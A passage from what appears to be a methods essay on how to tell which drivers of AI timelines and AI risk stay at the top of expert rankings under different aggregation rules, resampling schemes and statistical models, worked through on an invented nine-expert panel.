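Selection may affect dates as well as risks. Another commenter observed that people who expect AGI to be very distant have less reason to become leaders in AI safety. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes that even experts are often sceptical of research on catastrophic AI risk, and such experts are unlikely to attend a summit on the subject. The middle half of the summit's respondents gave dates between 2031 and 2036 for a 50% chance of AGI. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the middle half gave dates from about 2045 to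 after 2120 for full automation.

Panels recruited in different ways can agree on one question and disagree on another. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, the median best guess for AGI was 2032, a year before the summit's median of 2033. But only 40% of respondents thought there was at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing ten million people or more, while nobody at the summit put the probability of extinction or disempowerment below 5%. The two surveys asked about different outcomes, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that recruitment affected the estimates of risk much more than the dates.

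Respondents at the summit were also divided. They rated whether the field should spend more or less on preventing takeover by misaligned AI, on a scale from −2 to +2. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources, and those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. The two groups nearly cancelled out, giving an average of −0.14, which would have been positive if more of the guests had expected AGI by 2032.

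Some of that division may come from the question, which asked about resources "on the current margin". The commenter who criticised the guest list suspected that some people voted for more of everything, while others assumed a fixed budget in which any increase required a cut elsewhere. Different readings of the question can look the same in the votes as differences of opinion. Clearer wording would remove only the division caused by different readings, so it is worth asking a few respondents what they meant before fitting a model that sorts them into camps.

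### Bootstrapping a handful of people

Researchers often attach bootstrap intervals to results from very small panels, and these intervals are usually too narrow. The clearest example is the top-ranked area in O'Brien and colleagues' survey, which had a mean importance of 5.00 from three raters, so all three must have given it a 5. Every bootstrap resample would also contain three 5s, so the interval would run from 5 to 5, implying no uncertainty about a whole field's opinion from only three answers.

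When the answers vary more, the error is smaller but still considerable. The bootstrap treats the panel's spread as the population's, which shrinks the standard error of a mean by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), making it 13% too small for four people. The simplest bootstrap interval also ignores the uncertainty in estimating the spread from only four answers. The usual t-interval accounts for that uncertainty and is nearly twice as wide for four people. For eight people the bootstrap interval is still about a fifth too narrow, but for a few hundred the difference is negligible.

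Redrawing also cannot restore an opinion that nobody on the original panel held. If a fifth of all experts hold some view, a randomly chosen panel of eight will miss it 17% of the time, and a panel of three about half the time.

If a panel already includes the rival camps, the bootstrap shows how fragile the balance between them is. In about 37% of redrawn versions of the invented panel, compute-first experts have a majority, so compute wins every majority contest. This figure has a clear meaning only if the nine experts were drawn at random from the profession. If an organiser picked them, the four-to-five split resulted from the organiser's choices.

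## Methods for finding drivers that stay on top

Some drivers may stay near the top of a ranking even when their exact order changes. Whether a driver belongs to the stable subset depends on four choices: the list of aggregation rules, the changes made to the panel, the size k of the top group, and the share π of altered panels in which the driver must reach that group. Driver d is stable if

P(rank of d under rule f ≤ k) ≥ π, for every rule f on the list,

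where P is the share of altered panels. Ties count in a driver's favour, so it reaches the top k if fewer than k others score strictly higher. Calling a driver "robust" has no definite meaning until the analyst states all four choices.

The methods below differ mainly in which of these choices they vary. The example for each method uses the invented panel of nine experts and a top group of two drivers.

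### Intersecting the top groups of several rules

The simplest method is to hold the panel fixed, find the top k drivers under each rule on a list, and keep the drivers that appear every time. The result holds only for the listed rules, but a short proof can sometimes cover infinitely many rules.

Positional scoring rules give a fixed number of points for each place. Suppose that first place is worth 1, last place is worth 0, and the points never rise further down the list. First-place voting and the Borda count, after rescaling, are both rules of this kind. Let t₁ be the drop in points from first place to second, t₂ the drop from second to third, and so on to t₄. None of the drops is negative, and they add up to 1. If Tₖ(d) is the number of experts who place d among their top k, its score is

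T₁(d)·t₁ + T₂(d)·t₂ + T₃(d)·t₃ + T₄(d)·t₄.

| Driver | Top one | Top two | Top three | Top four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research automation | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Algorithms | 0 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Funding | 2 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Compute | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Regulation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Research automation matches or exceeds funding and regulation in every column, so neither can outscore it. Compute outscores it only if t₁ > t₂ + 3t₃ + 5t₄, and algorithms do only if t₁ < ⅔(t₂ + t₃). These conditions can't both hold, because t₂ + 3t₃ + 5t₄ is never smaller than ⅔(t₂ + t₃). So at most one driver can outscore research automation, which puts it in the top two under every such rule. It is also the Condorcet winner, so it comes first under Copeland's and Kemeny's rules.

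Algorithms' place at the top is less secure because no expert ranks them first. If first place is worth 1 point, second place is worth x and the rest are worth nothing, algorithms get 7x points and compute gets 4, so compute displaces algorithms when x is below 4/7. Algorithms can also drop out when first place is worth only slightly more than second. If the five places are worth 1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0, research automation gets 8.4 points, funding 8.3 and algorithms 8.1. Algorithms do worse when the drop in points after first place is large compared with the next two drops.

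Some rules outside this family also exclude them. Instant runoff repeatedly removes the driver with the fewest first places and transfers its votes to those experts' next choices. It removes algorithms first and then funding, after which research automation beats compute by 5 to 4.

### Keeping only the comparisons experts agree on

Another method leaves some pairs of drivers unordered. The analyst chooses a level of agreement and records driver d as above driver e only if at least that share of experts say so. The result is a partial order. In a list of m drivers, a driver's best possible rank is one plus the number of drivers recorded above it, and its worst is m minus the number recorded below it. A driver is securely in the top k if its worst possible rank is k or better.

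All nine members of the invented panel agree on only three of the ten comparisons, placing algorithms, research automation and funding each above regulation. If only these comparisons count, each of those three drivers could rank anywhere from first to fourth, regulation is fourth or fifth, and compute could have any rank. Requiring only seven of the nine to agree adds one comparison, algorithms above funding, which places algorithms in the top three. Under either rule, no driver is certain to be in the top two.

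Requiring less agreement among experts keeps more comparisons but can produce cycles. In a cycle of L drivers, every expert's ranking must contradict at least one of the L comparisons, so the comparisons can't all be supported by more than (L − 1)/L of the experts. With five drivers, requiring more than 80% agreement therefore rules out cycles, but with 24 drivers the requirement has to be above about 96%, which is close to unanimity.

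*On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (Arvan, De Silva and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of a ranking this method can preserve when experts mostly agree. Five professional engineers ranked eight short pieces of Java code by how hard they were to understand. The engineers could declare ties, and they revised their rankings over three Delphi rounds. The researchers then looked for the longest ranking that met each of several standards of agreement.

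| Standard | Snippets in the longest ranking | Number of such rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Every expert strictly agrees on every pair | 4 | 4 |
| No expert contradicts any pair, but ties are allowed | 5 | 6 |
| Experts may contradict one pair | 6 | 14 |
| Majority or average rank | 8 | 1 |

The full order of the eight snippets looks more decisive than the experts' answers. Two experts ranked snippet 4 as easier than snippet 5, two ranked it as harder, and the fifth ranked them equal. The published order puts snippet 5 first, so it must have broken a tie. Arvan and colleagues also count four pairs on which experts directly contradicted each other in the last round, but their published rankings contain five such pairs.

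The longest ranking covers four snippets and so includes only six comparisons, although the experts strictly agreed on 21 of 28. A stable subset can use all 21. Every expert places snippets 6 and 8 among the two hardest, if one expert's tie between 7 and 8 counts, but the experts disagree about which of the two is harder.

### Redrawing the panel

The bootstrap redraws the panel of experts repeatedly, whereas the two methods described so far keep it fixed. A driver's inclusion frequency is the share of redrawn panels in which it reaches the top k.

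Stability selection is a closely related method that uses random halves of the data. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, designed it to find the few variables that matter among thousands of candidates. For a ranking of drivers, the steps are:

1. Draw half the experts at random, without replacement.
2. Apply the aggregation rule to that half and record its top k.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
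4. Keep the drivers that reached the top k in at least a share π of the halves.

*Stability Selection for Structured Variable Selection* (2017) describes the procedure as compatible with any selection algorithm, so an aggregation rule will do.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on 115 samples of a bacterium that produces vitamin B2, with activity levels for 4,088 genes. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, which destroyed any real link between those genes and vitamin production. A standard regression method, tuned in the usual way, selected 14 of the shuffled genes. When they repeated the regression on random halves of the samples, at least four of the six intact genes stood out clearly from the shuffled ones. All six did when they added further randomness to the regression.

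The invented panel has only 126 possible groups of four experts, few enough to check them all instead of sampling at random. Under the Borda count, algorithms rank in the top two in 88% of groups, research automation in 75%, funding in 21% and compute in 17%. Copeland's rule gives the same top two in all 126 groups. Under first-place voting, compute ranks in the top two in 96% of groups, research automation in 89% and algorithms in fewer than 1%.

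Under the Borda count, the choice of cutoff changes which drivers are kept. A cutoff of 0.7 keeps algorithms and research automation, 0.8 keeps only algorithms, and 0.9 keeps no drivers. In contrast, Meinshausen and Bühlmann report that any cutoff between about 0.6 and 0.9 tends to give similar results.

Their procedure also keeps any variable that passes the cutoff under at least one setting, which is too lenient for a stable subset. If the settings were first-place voting and the Borda count, compute would pass at 0.9 because of its first places alone. To claim that a driver stays on top when the rule changes, the analyst has to use its lowest frequency under any rule, not its highest.

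The method's main attraction is a limit on false selections. If each half selects q items on average from a list of p, the expected number V of items kept by mistake satisfies

E(V) ≤ q² / [(2π − 1)p].

This limit on the expected number of mistakes is useful when there are thousands of genes. With 4,088 genes and a cutoff of 0.9, each half could select 57 genes and the expected number of mistakes would still be at most one. For a top five from a list of 24 risks, the same cutoff allows up to 1.3 expected mistakes. A cutoff of 0.6 raises the limit to 5.2, which gives no protection because a top five can't contain more than five mistakes.

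The limit also requires every unimportant item to be equally likely to be selected by mistake, an assumption that Meinshausen and Bühlmann admit may be stronger than one would like. It is implausible for AI drivers, because a much-discussed driver is more likely to be selected by mistake than an obscure one. It is also unclear what would count as a mistake, since most of the listed drivers probably matter to some degree. The frequencies are still informative without the limit, but they show only how much the result depends on who took part.

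Several variants of stability selection are relevant to small panels. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) describes one by Shah and Samworth that draws pairs of non-overlapping halves. They prove stronger guarantees for it when the selection method has a single fixed setting. *Trimming Stability Selection increases variable selection robustness* (2021) mentions keeping a fixed number of the most frequently selected items instead of using a cutoff. Keeping a fixed number is risky for drivers because it always returns a full list, even if the panel has no stable favourites.

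In *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates*, Beinrucker, Dogan and Blanchard (2014) extended the theory to subsamples of any size and proposed also drawing a random subset of the candidate items each time. For rankings, this tests how much a driver's place depends on which other drivers are listed. When the Borda count is applied to the invented panel in this test, algorithms and research automation are each in the top two of every shorter list that includes them, although their order can reverse.

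### Confidence sets for ranks

Inclusion frequencies have no direct interpretation as confidence levels. Magne Mogstad, Joseph Romano, Azeem Shaikh and Daniel Wilhelm developed a method that gives each item a range of ranks with a stated level of confidence. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, explain the calculation and provide software for it. To find the range for one driver, the analyst:

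1. estimates the difference between its score and every other driver's;
2. puts intervals around all these differences, wide enough that they all contain the true values together with 95% confidence;
3. counts the drivers whose scores are clearly higher and those whose scores are clearly lower;
4. gives the driver a best rank of one plus the first count, and a worst rank of m minus the second.

Using wider intervals that cover every pair of drivers at once gives ranges that hold for the whole list.

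The software can also report the set of drivers that might belong to the top k. This set contains the true top k with 95% confidence, so it usually has more than k drivers. A stricter, stable subset includes a driver only if the worst rank the data allow for it is k or better. Reporting both sets would separate the drivers that are probably in the top k from those that only might be.

The method rules out very little when applied to the experts' Borda points on the invented panel. Regulation trails algorithms, research automation and funding by more than five standard errors each, but no other difference reaches two. As with unanimous comparisons, algorithms, research automation and funding could each rank anywhere from first to fourth, regulation could rank fourth or fifth, and compute could have any rank. Four of the five drivers might therefore be in the top two, but none is certain to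 be.

This general method is reliable only for large samples, and the panel has only nine experts. For surveys in which each person names one top choice, Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data*, provide a version that is valid for a panel of any size. It compares two drivers by calculating the probability that a fair coin would split their votes at least as unevenly. Compute has four first places and algorithms have none, which is equivalent to four heads in a row and has a probability of 1/16, or about 6%. Even the widest gap on the panel therefore fails a 5% test before any correction for multiple comparisons. With the correction, a driver would need eight of the nine first places for the method to rank it above a driver with none.

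*Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) aims to provide similar guarantees for a broad class of statistical models. Like the bootstrap, all these methods assume a random sample, but a hand-picked panel is not a random sample.

### Drawing the weights at random

Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) was designed for decisions with several criteria, such as cost and safety, when nobody has settled how much each one matters. A computer draws a set of weights at random from all those considered possible, draws any uncertain scores from their ranges, and ranks the options. It repeats this thousands of times. An option's acceptability for a rank is the share of draws in which it gets that rank.

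For rankings of drivers, the points for each place can serve as the weights. The four drops t₁ to t₄ describe every positional rule on the invented panel. If every combination of drops that adds up to 1 is equally likely, the share of combinations that put a driver in a given place can be calculated exactly. Algorithms come first in 64% of combinations, research automation in 34% and compute in 2%. Research automation is always in the top two, as proved, and algorithms are in the top two in 82% of combinations.

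These percentages are shares of possible rules, and they depend on how the analyst draws the weights. An analyst could reasonably require the difference in weight between first and second place to be at least as large as the difference between second and third, and so on down the list. Algorithms would then reach the top two under only 46% of the rules, and compute would replace them under the rest. Research automation would still be in the top two under every rule. A result of 100% therefore deserves more trust than one of 82%, because it doesn't depend on how likely the analyst considers each rule.

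SMAA could also vary the weight given to each expert. This would show whether a driver stays near the top however much the analyst trusts each camp, though the result would again depend on which weights the analyst allows.

### Probabilities from a model

A statistical model can estimate how probable it is that a driver belongs to the true top group. The Mallows model assumes that there is one correct order and that a ranking becomes less likely, by a constant factor, with every pair it reverses. If that factor is (1 − p)/p, the model is close to Condorcet's, except that it allows only complete rankings without cycles. When all 120 orders are equally plausible at the outset, the probability of order R after seeing the answers is proportional to

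[p / (1 − p)]^S(R),

where S(R) is again the number of the experts' comparisons that agree with R. Adding up the probabilities of all the orders that have a driver in first or second place gives its probability of being in the top two.

With p = 0.6, that probability is 82% for algorithms, 73% for research automation, 26% for funding and 19% for compute. With p = 0.7, it rises to 95% for algorithms and 87% for research automation. A p of about 0.64 best fits the nine rankings.

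An analyst can use the Plackett-Luce model in much the same way. They start with a prior distribution over the drivers' weights, update it with the experts' answers, draw many sets of weights from the updated distribution, and count how often each driver has one of the k largest weights. The prior keeps the weights finite even if every expert puts the same driver first.

Both models address the reader's question more directly than an inclusion frequency does, but their results depend on their assumptions, in particular that disagreement is random error around one true order. With ninety experts in the same proportions as the invented panel and p = 0.6, the Mallows model would give a probability of more than 99.9% that algorithms and research automation are the true top two, even though forty of the ninety put compute first. The probability is that high because random errors would cancel out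 across experts, but the disagreement would not cancel out if the two camps hold different theories of AI progress.

The table shows the results for the invented panel. The last column gives ranges of ranks, and the other columns give either the share of cases in which each driver is in the top two or the probability that it is.

| Driver | Random place weights | Half-panels, Borda or Copeland | Half-panels, first places | Mallows, p = 0.6 | 95% range of ranks, Borda |
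|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research automation | 100% | 75% | 89% | 73% | 1–4 |
| Algorithms | 82% | 88% | under 1% | 82% | 1–4 |
| Compute | 10% | 17% | 96% | 19% | 1–5 |
| Funding | 8% | 21% | 73% | 26% | 1–4 |
| Regulation | 0% | 0% | under 1% | under 1% | 4–5 |

Of the two leading drivers, research automation holds its rank better when the rule changes, while algorithms hold theirs better when the panel changes under the Borda count. Research automation's rank depends on the balance between the camps, because it falls behind compute and algorithms in any group with three or more experts who rank compute first. Most experts in both camps rank algorithms second, so algorithms keep their position when the panel changes but can lose it under rules that reward first places.

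### Existing rankings of AI drivers

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have re-ranked the drivers of AI timelines or AI risk under several aggregation rules, so there is no recent direct test of which drivers stay on top or how closely the rankings correlate.

In the closest recent evidence, from Saeri and colleagues, three risks stayed in the top five of all four rankings. Those rankings differ in the question, the scenario or the measure of severity, so they don't show how combining the same answers under a different rule would affect the ranking.

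The conditional trees study of 2024 comes closer to a direct test, though its panel was very small. It ranked the eight superforecasters' 2030 questions by mean POM, standardised POM and pairwise wins. Spearman's correlation, calculated from the published values, is about 0.92 between mean POM and pairwise wins, 0.83 between pairwise wins and standardised POM, and 0.69 between mean and standardised POM. These correlations are fairly high, but no question ranks in the top two on all three measures. The questions about AI depriving people of rights or assets and about extinction-level pathogens are in the top three on every measure, and the question about deceptive behaviour is also in every top four.

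The high mean POM of the question about rights and assets depends on one forecaster, which leaves only the question about pathogens. Nobody has published the standardised scores and pairwise wins with each forecaster removed in turn. The pathogens question is a crux for eight sceptical forecasters, so it is weak evidence about what drives AI risk.

### How a stable subset can mislead

The number of rules matters less than how differently they treat the same answers. An analyst who wants a stable result can get one by choosing rules that hardly differ. On the invented panel, for example, adding Copeland's rule to the Borda count does not change the result in any of the 126 half-panels.

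Rules with similar definitions can still produce different orders. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), a study of how to combine rankings of AI models, compares two closely related rules that are often considered the same. One minimises the total distance from the rankings received, and the other adds up every available pairwise comparison. On one set of incomplete rankings, the rules give the same top two items but in a different order, so the choice of rule would matter to an analyst looking for a winner but not to one looking for a top group.

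Someone can also remove an unwelcome driver by adding rules, because a new rule can shrink the stable subset but never enlarge it. For example, adding first-place voting is enough to remove algorithms. The purpose of the ranking should determine which rules to include. Counting first places makes sense if a funder will support one driver, but less sense if the funder will support several.

A generous cutoff makes stability easy. If L unrelated lists each rank m items at random, the expected number of items in the top k of all of them is

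m(k/m)^L.

If three lists ranked the same 24 items at random, on average about 0.2 items would appear in all three top fives and 3 in all three top twelves. Finding three shared items is therefore strong evidence of agreement when the lists are top fives, but no more than chance would produce when they are top twelves. Score cutoffs also affect how many items stay on top. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), all 24 risks in the Delphi study still had more than a 5% probability of catastrophe with mitigations, but only five had more than 10%. Lowering the cutoff from 10% to 5% would therefore expand the shortlist from five risks to all 24.

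More seriously, a stable ranking can be wrong. If every expert on a panel makes the same mistake, all the rules will give the same order, every half-panel will reproduce it, and the models will give it a probability close to 1. Experts can also come to agree more without becoming more accurate. Over the three rounds of the code-comprehension study, Kendall's W rose from 0.74 to 0.93, and the number of pairs on which all five engineers agreed rose from 13 to 21. The rankings alone can't show whether the engineers corrected one another's errors or were persuaded by the most confident arguments.

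Other evidence of accuracy is scarce. Sarma and colleagues observe that experts necessarily have no track record of predicting AGI, so analysts cannot check whether drivers that stayed at the top of earlier panels turned out to matter. Experts' opinions also change, so a driver that passes every test in one of these surveys could fail in the next. For example, between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panelists raised their expectations of how much AI will affect society by 2040.

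Stability is still worth measuring, because a driver that ranks first only under one ranking rule, or only when one particular expert is included, is a poor basis for a decision. If a driver stays first through these changes, there is less reason to doubt its rank, but some reasons remain.

### A procedure to fix in advance

Most of these problems get worse when analysts choose the rules, cutoff and panel changes after seeing the answers. The organisers of a survey can prevent this by publishing a plan before they open the data. It should cover the following steps:

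1. State the decision that the ranking will inform, and take k from it. A funder with money for three programmes needs a top three.
2. Fix the list of drivers, including which overlapping entries to merge, and say how to treat ties, blanks and "don't know".
3. Choose a few rules that differ in kind, such as first-place voting, the Borda count and a majority rule, and add the mean and median if the survey collects scores. Run the rules on simulated rankings first, and drop any rule that almost never changes the top group.
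4. Specify how the panel will change: random halves, the removal of each expert in turn, and separate results for camps defined by another question. Fix π and the number of draws.
5. Shuffle the drivers at random within each expert's ranking, repeat the whole analysis many times, and record how many drivers survive by chance.
6. Publish every driver's inclusion frequency under every rule, with ranges of ranks, so that readers can apply a different cutoff. Release the anonymous answers too if the experts have agreed.
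7. Label any analysis added later as exploratory.

The plan should also commit the organisers to reporting the stable subset even if it is empty. Suppose the plan for the invented panel specified first-place voting, the Borda count, Copeland's rule, a top two, half-panels and a cutoff of 70%. Only research automation would pass, with a lowest frequency of 75%. With a cutoff of 80%, no driver would pass.
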